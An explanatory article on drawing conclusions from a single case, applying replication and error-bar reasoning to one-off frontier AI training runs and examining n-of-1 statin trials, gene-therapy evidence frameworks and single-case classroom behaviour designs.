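# Inference from a single case: methods from cosmology, geology, evolutionary biology, climate science and medicine, and their use for one frontier training run

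## What repetition does, and what a single case lacks

Inference from a single case means drawing a conclusion about something that happened once and that nobody can repeat. Cosmologists have one universe to observe. Geologists and evolutionary biologists have one Earth with one history, climate scientists have one record of the weather, and a doctor often wants to know what a drug did to a particular patient, rather than to patients on average. Few of them can repeat the whole process on fresh subjects, as laboratory scientists usually do, and see how much the results differ. Yet these fields reach conclusions that hold up, using quite different methods. Developers of large AI models now face the same difficulty. The biggest models cost so much to train that a developer usually trains each one once, and must then decide what to conclude from that run.

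### What a replicate supplies

A replicate is an independent repetition of the whole process that produced the case. A researcher can easily take many measurements without repeating the parts of that process that matter. *Replication* (Blainey, Krzywinski and Altman, 2014) shows this with simulated mice. In the simulation, the variance of a gene's activity is 1 between mice, 2 between cells of the same mouse, and 0.5 between readings of the same cell. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean; its square root is the standard deviation.) The total variance is 3.5, and the researcher can take 48 readings.

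One reading from each of 48 mice samples every source of variation 48 times. If the researcher instead reads 48 cells from one mouse, the estimated variance is about 2.5. This is too low because the data include no differences between mice, and the researcher can't tell how far off it is. Reading a single cell 48 times is the worst of these designs, but it gives the smallest error bars, because its estimated variance of 0.5 includes only the instrument's noise.

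So a replicate supplies an estimate of how much the outcome would vary if the whole process ran again. Further measurements of the same case sharpen the picture of that case and add nothing to this estimate. Altman and Krzywinski (2015), in *Sources of Variation*, give the general rule: divide the variance from each source by the number of times the study independently samples that source, then add up the results. For one case measured n times, this becomes

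variance of the case's average = between-case variance + (within-case variance ÷ n)

A researcher can bring the second term ever closer to zero by increasing n, but the first term is not divided by n and will not change until there is another case.

### A training run as a case

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text in small batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text slightly better. Fine-tuning continues this on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour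 more probable. Developers increasingly seek gains in the stages after pretraining, together called post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. If a developer keeps the recipe (the model's design, the data and the settings), changes the seed and trains again from the start, the second run is a replicate of the first. A later checkpoint of the first run is not a replicate, because it shares its starting weights and most of its history with the earlier checkpoints, much as two cells from the same mouse share a history.

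Researchers have made real replicates of small models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 25 times with different random seeds. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They did this because thousands of papers had drawn conclusions about BERT from a handful of published checkpoints, which made it hard to separate the merits of BERT's design from the quirks of one copy. They call the copy the artifact and the process that made it the procedure.

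The MultiBERTs paper also gives an example. Someone measures gender bias in one model and gets 0.35. Applying a remedy to that model lowers the figure to 0.25, while training a new model from scratch with the remedy built in gives 0.30. To tell whether building the remedy in is worse than adding it afterwards, they would need to know how much the measure varies between models trained the same way. Across the 25 untreated BERTs, it ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

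The ideal experiment would train many models with a given change to the recipe and many without it, then compare the averages. Nobody does this at the frontier, meaning the largest current scale. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors to train, and that developers have to make design decisions at a scale where they can train only once. A developer with the budget for a second run would have an obvious reason to spend it on a better recipe, and the second run would then not be a replicate.

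### One score, two error bars

Suppose a developer finishes a run and gives the model a test of 400 questions. Scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 10 points. Models trained on the same recipe with different seeds would differ in their true average with a standard deviation of 3 points. (Both figures are invented for the example.)

The within-case term is 10² ÷ 400, or 0.25. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.5. That is the right error bar for a claim about this model, whose average on another 400 questions of the same kind would probably land within a point or so of this one. A claim about the recipe adds the between-case term, so the variance is 3² + 0.25 = 9.25 and the standard error is 3.04, about six times as large.

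The gap matters when anyone compares two models. Suppose a rival's model, trained once on a different recipe with the same spreads, scores two points higher on its own draw of 400 questions. The standard error of the difference between the two models is 0.71, so the rival very likely has the better model for this sort of question. But the standard error of the difference between the two recipes is 4.3, more than twice the two-point lead, so it would be rash to copy the rival's recipe because of this result.

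A longer test hardly reduces the uncertainty about the recipe. With 40,000 questions, the error bar for the model shrinks to 0.05, while the one for the recipe goes from 3.04 to 3.00. Five runs, each tested on a different set of 80 questions, 400 in all, would reduce the recipe's error bar to 1.43.

The example gives the 3 without deriving it. The developer can calculate the 10 from one run, because the 400 answers differ among themselves, but can't calculate the 3 from those answers. The 3 has to come from outside the case, and arguments over a single case are very often about whether the outside source was a fair one.

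In practice even the 0.5 tends to be missing or wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger unseen pool and recommends reporting the standard error with every score. Related questions carry less independent information than the same number of unrelated ones, and Miller found that allowing for this can more than triple the standard error. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. A re-analysis of a public ranking for *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Correcting these errors is worthwhile, but it improves only the measurement of finished models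 and gives no information about the spread between seeds.

### Three claims that one case can prompt

If a developer adds a collection of mathematics problems partway through training and the model's arithmetic score then jumps, someone might claim that the jump is larger than the score's normal variation, that the problems caused it in this run, or that the same problems would cause a jump in the next run. People move from one of these claims to another without noticing, even though there can be good evidence for one and almost none for another. The jump may be larger than normal variation but have some other cause, or the problems may have caused it this time only because they happened to be added at a favourable moment.

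We can call an event unusual without making any claim about its cause, but we need a spread of ordinary outcomes to compare it with.

Courts have long distinguished between whether something can cause a harm and whether it did so in a particular case. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a 2014 lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual women. The court found the general claim unproven at doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams, but open to consideration at 80. It found the individual claim unproven in the two test cases, and Pfizer won. Dawid and Musio point out that the individual question is odd because everyone may agree that a woman took the drug and then fell ill, yet still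 be uncertain whether the drug caused the illness.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2022), in *How to Learn about Causes in the Single Case*, argues that the general claim does not always have to come first, and that investigators often establish a cause in one case without any comparison case. NASA's investigators traced the loss of the Challenger space shuttle to a failed seal without a similar loss to compare it with. Her own example is a person who swallows poison, takes an emetic, and survives. The poison usually kills, and nothing else about the person explains the survival. The person took the emetic before the stomach had absorbed much poison, then vomited. The vomit contained a good deal of poison, and the remaining symptoms matched the dose that stayed in the body. This is strong evidence that the emetic saved the person, though all of it depends on general knowledge of how poisons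 and emetics work.

Cartwright does not allow the step from there to "it would happen again", and she is as strict about large randomised trials as about case studies. A trial in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved learning, but when California cut its class sizes in 1996–97, learning did not improve across the state. In her deliberately simplified telling, Tennessee had spare classrooms and trained teachers, and California had neither. The Tennessee trial had plenty of repetition, but all of it was under Tennessee's conditions. A claim about the next case also needs grounds for thinking that the conditions that made the cause work will be present there.

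### What would have happened otherwise

A counterfactual is what would have happened to the same case if the supposed cause had been absent. For example, would this woman have diabetes today if she had never taken Lipitor? Dawid and Musio hold that one can forecast a drug's effects without asking such questions, but must ask them to attribute an illness to it. Cartwright denies that the counterfactual is the essence of causation in a single case. Nobody ever observes a counterfactual, so anyone who relies on one must infer it from other evidence, usually from other cases where the cause was absent.

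That substitution is fair only under exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the compared units would not change what we expect before seeing the results. If a coin flip decides which of two patients gets a drug, a doctor has no reason to expect a worse outcome from either. The assumption fails if the doctor chooses to give the drug to the sicker patient.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. If 12 in 100 women like her develop diabetes on the drug and 6 in 100 develop it without the drug (these figures are also invented), her diagnosis has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of her having taken the drug.

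That ratio bears on whether she took the drug, but it does not settle whether the drug made her ill. Even perfect data on women exchangeable with her would not settle that. The 6 who would fall ill anyway may all be among the 12 who fall ill on the drug, in which case the drug caused half of the 12 illnesses. Or the drug may protect those 6 and harm 12 others, in which case it caused all 12. Both possibilities predict the same figures, and the data can't distinguish them because no woman both takes the drug and abstains. So the probability that Lipitor caused this woman's diabetes lies between one half and one. Dawid and Musio show that further observations on the individual can narrow such an interval, but in general cannot reduce it to a single value.

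### Substitutes for repetition

Some investigators create repetition within a single case. A doctor can give one patient a drug and a placebo in random order over many months, then compare months instead of patients. A teacher can introduce a classroom measure, withdraw it and bring it back, or start it at staggered dates, and watch whether behaviour changes each time. Within one training run, researchers can randomly choose which documents to include, then compare the model's outputs on the included and excluded documents. König and colleagues warn of interference, in which training on one document alters the outcome for another.

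When researchers can't experiment on a case, they can simulate the repetitions they lack. Cosmologists generate artificial universes from the accepted theory and count how often chance alone produces an anomaly like the one observed, allowing for other anomalies they might have noticed. Climate scientists run one model many times from slightly different starting points to get an ensemble, a range of histories that could have happened. To assess the role of human-caused warming in a single heatwave, they estimate how probable the heatwave was in the actual climate and how probable it would have been without that warming.

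Related cases can help too. Partial pooling estimates a value for one case by taking a weighted average of that case's own data and data from related cases, which is one way to get a number like the 3. Evolutionary biologists count how often a trait arose independently in separate lineages, or rerun evolution in laboratory populations.

Other methods don't need repeats. Geologists look for consilience, the agreement of independent kinds of evidence on one explanation. Researchers can also use process tracing to follow the intermediate steps between a suspected cause and its effect, much as Cartwright does with the emetic. Some cases could be noticed only if they turned out a certain way. For example, a planet can have observers of its own only if life began there. In such cases, researchers can work out how much of the apparent evidence that condition would have produced by itself.

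## The SAMSON statin trial: randomised repeats in one patient

None of the women who sued over Lipitor could show whether she would have developed diabetes without it. Muscle pain is easier to study than diabetes because it comes and goes. A patient who blames a drug for the pain can take it in some months, skip it in others, and compare. An n-of-1 trial does this formally. One patient goes through several periods on the treatment and several on a comparison, usually a placebo, in random order.

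According to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025), Hogben and Sim presented the idea to doctors in 1953, but its first effective advocate was Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada, thirty years later. Guyatt and colleagues set out the method in *Determining Optimal Therapy*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986.

The method requires a stable, chronic condition, a treatment that acts and wears off quickly, and symptoms that return to their usual level after each period (Schmid and Yang, 2022, *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*). A cold would be unsuitable because it will be better next month whatever the patient takes.

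Carryover is an effect that outlasts the period in which the patient took the treatment. If a drug taken in March still causes aches in April, and April is a placebo month, some of the drug's aches are counted under the placebo and the drug's side effects are underestimated. The usual remedy is a washout, a gap without treatment between periods. Where a gap would be unsafe or make the trial too long, researchers can instead discard the first measurements of each period. Either way, they have to know roughly how long the effect lasts. If it halves every week, a sixteenth of it is left after four weeks. But one patient switches treatments only a few times, so it is hard to estimate from that patient's own data how fast the effect fades.

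### Sixty people who had given up statins

Statins lower cholesterol and so help to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Most people who start taking them stop, usually because of side effects. Yet in placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants, symptoms were no more common on statins than on placebo. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* that this is little comfort to someone whose legs ache. Their trial, SAMSON, gave each patient an individual answer about whether the statin was causing their symptoms.

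The SAMSON trial recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms and did not intend to try again. All had developed symptoms within two weeks of starting, so a month was long enough for symptoms to appear. Each person got twelve bottles, one per month. Four held atorvastatin (Lipitor) at 20 milligrams a day, four held identical-looking placebo tablets, and four were empty. A statistician put the bottles in random order, and neither the patients nor the other trial staff knew which tablets were which. Every day the patients scored their symptoms in a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable.

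The average symptom score was 8.0 in the months without tablets, 15.4 in the placebo months and 16.3 in the statin months. The patients did feel worse on statins than on no tablets, by 8.3 points, but they also felt 7.4 points worse on placebo. The 0.9-point difference between statin and placebo is well within what chance would produce (p = 0.39). Howard and colleagues conclude that most of these patients' symptoms came from the nocebo effect, which is harm caused by expecting a tablet to be harmful.

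Patients could stop a month's tablets early if the symptoms became unbearable, and 31 of the 60 did so at least once. They cut short 46 of 213 statin months (22 per cent) and 38 of 221 placebo months (17 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. Symptoms usually faded after an early stop. Including those better days in the average would have understated the symptoms patients had on the tablets, so for the main comparison the researchers replaced them with statistical estimates of how the patient would have felt if they had kept taking the tablets.

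Eleven people did not finish the year, five of them because of severe symptoms. One of the five had marked symptoms in both statin months and left before trying a placebo month. If statins do harm a few people, some of those people may be among the ones who left, and their incomplete records can't show whether statins caused their symptoms.

Without the empty months, scores of 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on statins would fit a group of people who ached at about 16 all the time and wrongly blamed their tablets. The empty months also provide evidence against carryover as the reason for the high placebo scores. An empty month was as likely as a placebo month to follow a statin month, so lingering statin symptoms would have raised the scores in both, but scores were much lower in the empty months. However, patients knew when their bottle was empty, so the 7.4-point gap between placebo and empty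 months includes every effect of knowingly taking a tablet, perhaps including a readiness to give an ordinary ache a higher score.

Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 patients were back on statins, including ten who had stopped tablets early during the trial. In a later article, *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, Howard, Wood and Francis (2022) credit this to patients seeing their own results. That is plausible, but some similar people would also have managed to restart statins by simply trying again, and the trial had no comparison group of such people.

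### Why stopping and restarting misleads

Before SAMSON, many of these patients had felt bad on a statin, stopped it and felt better, then restarted it and felt worse. Doctors recommend this sort of test, but it can make a statin appear to cause symptoms even if the drug does nothing.

The reason is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. In an invented example, a patient's symptoms average 10 on the SAMSON scale, with or without statins, and 40 per cent of any month's departure from that average persists into the next month. In a bad month her score reaches 25, so she stops the tablets. Her expected score the next month is 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 16, an improvement of 9 points. Later she has a good month, at 4, and feels well enough to restart. Her expected score the next month is 10 − 0.4 × 6 = 7.6, which is 3.6 points worse. Her symptoms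 are therefore likely to ease after she stops the statin and worsen after she restarts it, even though the statin has no effect on them.

The problem is that she chose when to stop based on her symptoms. A schedule fixed in advance prevents this, and randomising it also makes the drug months unlikely to coincide with a bad winter or a slow recovery.

A schedule alone isn't enough, because it leaves the nocebo effect in place. A patient who follows the schedule and records every score will still see symptoms rise on the tablets and fall off them, and won't know whether the cause is the statin or the act of taking a tablet. In SAMSON, scores fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50 per cent of occasions with the statin and 60 per cent with the placebo. Rapid relief therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.8, as evidence that the tablet was a statin. A ratio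 of 1 would mean no evidence either way, and 0.8 is too close to 1 to be useful to a doctor, although many patients had taken rapid relief as proof that the statin caused their symptoms.

### What one patient's year can prove

Each patient in SAMSON supplied up to about 240 daily scores from tablet months, but scores from neighbouring days resemble each other, a property called autocorrelation. A patient with flu, for example, will have a run of bad scores. The scores are therefore not independent, rather like the 48 cells from one mouse. De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review of published medical n-of-1 trials, 84 per cent of which ignored autocorrelation. The statistician randomised months, so each patient provides eight independent units for comparing statin with placebo.

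A randomisation test uses the way those eight months got their labels. If the statin makes no difference to a particular patient compared with placebo, each month's score would have been the same whichever tablets were in the bottle, and a different draw would have changed only the labels. With the empty months kept where they are, there are 70 ways to choose which four of the other eight months get the statin, and if the draw was fair, all 70 were equally likely.

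Suppose the patient's average scores were 22, 17, 25 and 19 in the statin months and 14, 18, 11 and 15 in the placebo months (invented again). The statin average is 20.75 and the placebo average is 14.5, a difference of 6.25. There are 70 ways to assign the statin and placebo labels to these eight scores. Only one other arrangement gives a difference at least as large, the one that swaps the statin month at 17 with the placebo month at 18. That makes 2 of the 70 arrangements, so the one-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

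If the four worst months had all been statin months, the p-value would have been 1/70, or 0.014. That is the smallest p-value the test can give, however bad the statin months were, because the actual order is always one of the 70. The test assumes that the order was drawn at random and that effects don't carry over from one month to the next. It doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve or months to be independent.

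StatinWISE, a trial run at about the same time, gives a weaker test for each patient. Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2021, *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms*) recruited 200 people who had stopped statins, or were thinking of stopping, because of muscle symptoms. Each was to have six two-month periods, three on atorvastatin and three on placebo. To avoid carryover, the researchers counted only the last seven days of each period. They also ensured that nobody got the same treatment three periods in a row, and used only eight sequences. The smallest possible one-sided p-value for one patient is therefore 1/8, compared with 1/20 if the six periods could have come in any order.

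Pooling the patients' results, though, gave a precise estimate. Among the 151 who supplied scores for both treatments, symptom scores on a scale from 0 to 10 were 0.11 lower on the statin, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 lower to 0.14 higher. This agrees with SAMSON's comparison of statin and placebo. StatinWISE had no periods without tablets, so it can't show how much of the aching came from taking tablets and how much would have been there anyway.

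Patients who finished StatinWISE got their own results to discuss with their doctor. Seventeen out of 113 had scored at least one point worse on the statin, and the researchers told them that the statin might be contributing to their symptoms. Some of the 17 must have scored worse by chance, which can strongly affect a comparison of three statin periods with three placebo periods. Nine of the 17 still planned to go back to statins.

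Luck could also make a patient in SAMSON appear to have side effects from the statin. If 60 patients all completed the year and statins had no effect on any of them, we should still expect about one (60 ÷ 70) to have their four worst tablet months all fall on the statin. Howard and colleagues mention one participant, number 43, who may have had a true drug side effect. That record should be judged as one of the many they looked at.

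### The ratio that failed

The SAMSON researchers had not planned to rely on group averages. With their patient advisers, they had chosen to calculate a "nocebo ratio" for each person:

nocebo ratio = (placebo score − no-tablet score) ÷ (statin score − no-tablet score)

A ratio of 1 would mean that placebo caused symptoms as severe as the statin did, and a ratio of 0 would mean that placebo caused none. The ratio is easy to explain to a patient, and the investigators expected everyone's to fall between those values. They had assumed that people who had given up statins because of side effects would feel clearly worse on statins than on nothing.

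Some participants' symptoms hardly changed between months with and without tablets. Participant 53 had almost no symptoms all year, and participant 10 had intense symptoms all year. For people like these, the bottom of the fraction (the statin score minus the no-tablet score) is close to zero and can be positive or negative. Someone who scores 10 with no tablets, 12 on placebo and 10.2 on the statin has a ratio of 10. If the statin score were 9.8 instead, a difference nobody would notice, the ratio would be −10. The average of the individual ratios was 2.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, which is too wide for the average to be informative.

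On the advice of an independent statistician, the researchers switched to averaging the scores across patients before dividing, which gave 0.90. (The rounded averages above give 7.4 ÷ 8.3, or 0.89.) This works because the group's average statin score was well above its no-tablet score, so the denominator was not close to zero. They also reported the failed figure from the original method.

Unlike the old ratio, the new one describes the group as a whole, and people with severe symptoms count for more in it than people with mild ones. A group ratio of 0.90 does not mean that nine tenths of each patient's symptoms were nocebo, because it could also come from many patients with no drug effect and a few with a substantial one.

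### Borrowing from the other patients

Averaging everyone together throws away what is particular to one patient, and using one patient's data alone leaves that patient at the mercy of a few odd months. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, and in a series of n-of-1 trials it has a simple form:

weight = between-patient variance ÷ (between-patient variance + squared standard error)

estimate = series average + weight × (patient's own result − series average)

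Suppose a patient's statin months were 10 points worse than her placebo months, with a standard error of 6. Suppose also that the average effect across the series is 1 point, and that patients' true effects have a standard deviation of 3. The weight on her own result is 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2, so the estimate of her true effect is 1 + 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 2.8 points.

The estimate is well below her recorded difference of 10 because a true effect that large would put her three standard deviations above the average patient, which is rare, whereas an error of 6 or more points in her measured effect is quite ordinary. Most of her 10 is therefore probably noise. If a longer trial had reduced her standard error to 2, the weight on her own result would have been 0.69 and the estimate 7.2. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, and it is weakest when the patient's own data are precise or when true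 effects differ a lot between patients.

Schmid and Yang justify the shrinkage by assuming that patients are exchangeable. If a blood test had shown muscle damage in this patient, that assumption would fail, and the other patients' average would be the wrong value to shrink towards. Cases of very different scale raise the same difficulty. The formula also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. If statins do nothing to nearly everyone but cause real damage to one person in a hundred, the formula will shrink that person's result along with the chance results.

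The series has to supply the between-patient deviation of 3 as well, and that takes a reasonable number of patients.

Even a sophisticated model can't make up for an unrandomised comparison. Schmid and Yang's worked example is a study of 54 children with inflammatory bowel disease, who alternated between a strict diet and a looser version of it. By the study's criteria, 21 of them responded to the strict diet, meaning that their pain had probably improved compared with their usual diet. But the usual diet always came first, for two weeks, so regression to the mean could account for some of that improvement. Only the order of the two special diets was randomised, and most of the children showed little difference between those two.

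### When nobody can withdraw the treatment

Randomised repeats are impossible when a treatment is permanent. In 2025 Musunuru and colleagues described an infant with a severe inherited liver disorder that causes ammonia to build up in the blood. They treated the child with a gene editor made to correct that child's own mutation, and afterwards the infant could eat more protein and needed less medicine. Because an edit to DNA is permanent, researchers cannot follow it with a placebo month or randomise the order of treatment and placebo. A therapy made for one child also has no large group of similar patients to split into treatment and control groups.

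In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued non-binding draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), on how developers might show that such therapies work. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a notice from AABB, an association for blood and cell therapies, summarises the framework's five main elements. The developer identifies a specific abnormality with a clear connection to the disease, and makes a therapy that acts directly on it. There should be good data on the disease's natural history, meaning its course in untreated people. The developer then confirms that the therapy hit its target, and shows that the patient improved.

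Natural history replaces the placebo months as evidence of what would have happened without treatment. This evidence is stronger when the disease is more predictable. Suppose half of all treated infants would improve by a certain amount if the therapy worked. If only 1 in 100 untreated infants improves that much, the improvement has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favour of the therapy. If 20 in 100 do, the ratio is 2.5, and the same improvement is weak evidence. The untreated infants also have to be comparable to the treated ones. Records from twenty years ago may describe children who had worse care or a later diagnosis.

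Checking whether the edit succeeded also helps interpret the result. If it failed, something else caused any improvement, and if the child doesn't improve after a successful edit, the theory of the disease may be wrong. Even with a known mechanism and a confirmed edit, the child might have got better anyway. Doctors tend to treat when symptoms are at their worst, so regression to the mean could explain an improvement here too. The draft recommends a period of observation before treatment begins, according to a summary from Becaris Publishing.

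None of this replaces blinding. Patients who gave up statins also had a believable explanation for their symptoms (a drug that acts throughout the body) and felt better soon after stopping, but placebo produced the same pattern. For a gene therapy, the safest evidence is a measurement that hope can't easily affect, such as the level of ammonia in the blood.

These substitutes are also poor at detecting modest effects. An article carried by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, reports that patient organisations want therapies that slow a disease to qualify, as well as those with dramatic results. Slowing is hard to show in one child because the child's decline will often still fall within the range seen in untreated children, and the usual ways to detect it, more patients or repeated periods, are unavailable. Randomised repeats can detect a small effect provided the patient returns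 to the same state whenever the treatment stops. Otherwise, the effect must be large enough to stand out from everything known about untreated patients.

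## Classroom behaviour studies: reversal and staggered baselines

A teacher can start and stop praising a pupil much as a patient can start and stop taking a tablet, but there is no placebo for praise. Psychologists working in schools in the 1960s instead changed how a teacher behaved on chosen dates and recorded whether the pupil's behaviour changed on the same dates.

Hall, Lund and Jackson (1968), in *Effects of teacher attention on study behavior*, studied one first-grade and five third-grade pupils who often disrupted class and dawdled. For a baseline, they recorded how much each pupil studied while the teacher behaved as usual. The teacher then paid attention to the pupil after periods of study and ignored the pupil at other times, and study rose sharply. Next, the teacher briefly gave attention only when the pupil had not been studying, and study fell to a low rate again. When the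 teacher went back to rewarding study, it rose once more.

In a reversal design, or ABAB, periods without the treatment (A) alternate with periods of treatment (B). *Using Single-Case Designs to Build Evidence*, a 2025 guide from the US health department's Office of Population Affairs, recommends this design for outcomes that should change when the treatment starts.

### Why one change is not enough

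Suppose a pupil starts studying more in the week his teacher begins rewarding study with attention, but he also moved away from a talkative friend that week. When the teacher stops giving the attention, he should study less if the attention caused the change, but not if the new seat did. Returning to baseline therefore tests the two explanations against each other, and restarting the treatment tests them again.

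Suppose, for illustration, that unrelated events would produce a change in the predicted direction at any given switch one time in ten, and that attention, if it works, would produce one nine times in ten. If the behaviour changes as predicted at the first switch, the likelihood ratio in favour of attention is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If it does so at all three switches, the ratio is 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the unrelated events at each switch are independent of those at the others. If a classroom assistant is present in both B phases and absent in both A phases, three switches provide no more evidence than one.

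In the reversal phase of the 1968 study, the teacher stopped giving pupils attention for studying and gave it for dawdling instead. Because the pupils still got attention, a general loss of it can't explain why they studied less. But rewarding dawdling may have reduced study more than simply ending the programme would have. The phase is therefore good evidence that attention affected these pupils, but it doesn't reliably show how much they would study if the teacher just stopped the programme.

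Finding the same pattern in six pupils makes a fluke less likely, but it does not show how a typical pupil would respond, because the six were not a random sample of a larger population. *Analyzing Two-Phase Single-Case Data with Non-overlap and Mean Difference Indices* (2016) states that single-case researchers generalise by repeating a study elsewhere rather than by random sampling.

### Staggered starts

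Some treatments can't or shouldn't be reversed. A pupil who has learned to read won't forget how when the lessons stop, and it would be wrong to withdraw a treatment that has stopped a child from hitting himself to see whether he starts again. A multiple-baseline design avoids both problems. The researcher records several baselines at once and starts the same treatment on each at a different time. The baselines can be different people, different settings, or different behaviours of one person.

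*Teachers and parents as researchers using multiple baseline designs* (Hall, Cristler and colleagues, 1970) describes a fifth-grade teacher whose pupils came back late from recess. She recorded lateness after the morning, noon and afternoon recesses. Then she put up a chart headed "Today's Patriots" that listed the pupils who were on time. The chart covered only the noon recess at first, and she later extended it to the other two. The paper also describes a teacher who responded to poor quiz grades with after-school tutoring, and parents who responded to unfinished chores with an earlier bedtime. Behaviorist Book Club's summary for practitioners, which has the same title, describes the gains as immediate and large.

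Here is an invented version of the recess experiment, with the average number of late pupils per day:

| Recess | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon (chart from week 2) | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Morning (chart from week 3) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Afternoon (chart from week 4) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

In week 2, only noon lateness falls. A stern letter to parents or a spell of cold weather would probably have affected all three recesses, so the two that haven't changed show roughly what noon would have looked like without the chart. Something else could have changed at noon alone, such as a ball game ending, but to explain the full pattern, similar coincidences would also have to occur in the morning in week 3 and in the afternoon in week 4.

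### How much data the standards ask for

The What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for judging education research, convened a panel that wrote its first pilot standards for these designs (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010, *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation*). CEC Division for Research (2019), a body of special-education researchers, quotes the 2017 version, under which a multiple-baseline study needs at least six phases with at least five data points in each to get the top rating. Six phases means three baselines, each with a "before" and an "after", so the study has three chances to demonstrate the effect. An ABAB study also has three, one at each switch. The invented recess data would pass, since a school week has five days.

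The Division for Research objects to the rule and wants it changed. Each extra day of baseline delays help for a child who may need it. But researchers still work to the figure of five. *Remote delivery of culturally adapted prevent-teach-reinforce for families*, a 2026 study of young autistic children, cites it as the clearinghouse's minimum.

The latest What Works Clearinghouse handbook, Version 5.0 (2022), also has rules on concurrence, meaning that the baselines must overlap in time. If the teacher had recorded noon lateness in autumn and morning lateness in spring, the teacher could not have used the morning figures to check whether something else was affecting lateness in autumn.

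Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the programmes, that the clearinghouse's contracts were among those the government cancelled that February. The clearinghouse was working again a year later, when Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026) counted 271 study reviews completed since October.

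### Correlated readings

Twenty days of records on one pupil are worth less than twenty independent readings, for the same reason that a SAMSON patient's daily scores were. For a long series, a standard approximation is:

effective number of readings = n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

Here n is the number of readings and r is the correlation between one day's reading and the next. With 20 readings and an r of 0.4, the effective number is 20 × 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 8.6 readings. The true standard error is then about one and a half times what the ordinary formula gives. When a treatment does nothing, a t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages, should give a false alarm one time in twenty. With this much correlation, the rate would be roughly one in five.

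The opposite error is also possible. De Carvalho and colleagues point out that ignoring autocorrelation sometimes inflates the standard error and hides a real effect.

One could estimate r and correct for it. *Some t-tests for N-of-1 trials with serial correlation* presents t-tests that do this, and their false-alarm rates are closer to the intended level than those of the ordinary test. But they still produce too many false alarms in short series, such as the usual classroom phase of five or ten readings, mainly because so few readings give a poor estimate of r.

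### What experts see in a graph

Most researchers in this field start by plotting the readings, marking the phases, and judging by eye whether the behaviour changed when the treatment did, rather than by running a statistical test. Few people would hesitate over the recess data above, but real graphs are often much less clear.

Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021), in *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, gave five experts 1,024 simulated graphs, each with one baseline phase and one treatment phase. On average, two experts agreed on only 75 per cent of the graphs. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people who each answer "yes" at random half the time will agree on about 50 per cent.

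A follow-up, *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods* (2022), found more agreement among five experts, 84.3 per cent on average, with pairs ranging from 72 to 91 per cent. It also reports kappa, which removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts averaged 0.66, and the worst pair managed 0.43.

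Part of the trouble is that *Analyzing Two-Phase Single-Case Data* found no set of well-founded formal rules that covers everything a visual judge looks at. Autocorrelation adds to the difficulty, because correlated readings can drift upwards for a week without any underlying trend. *Comparing the Bayesian Unknown Change-Point Model and Simulation Modeling Analysis* (2021) warns that such drift is hard to tell from a real trend on a graph.

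Many researchers now report a statistic alongside the graph. A popular one is the nonoverlap of all pairs, which compares each baseline reading with each treatment reading and gives the share of pairs in which the treatment reading is better, counting ties as half. If the daily numbers of late pupils are 7, 8, 6, 9 and 7 before the chart and 2, 3, 1, 6 and 2 afterwards, there are 25 pairs. The treatment reading is lower in 24 and equal in one, so the result is 24.5 ÷ 25, or 0.98.

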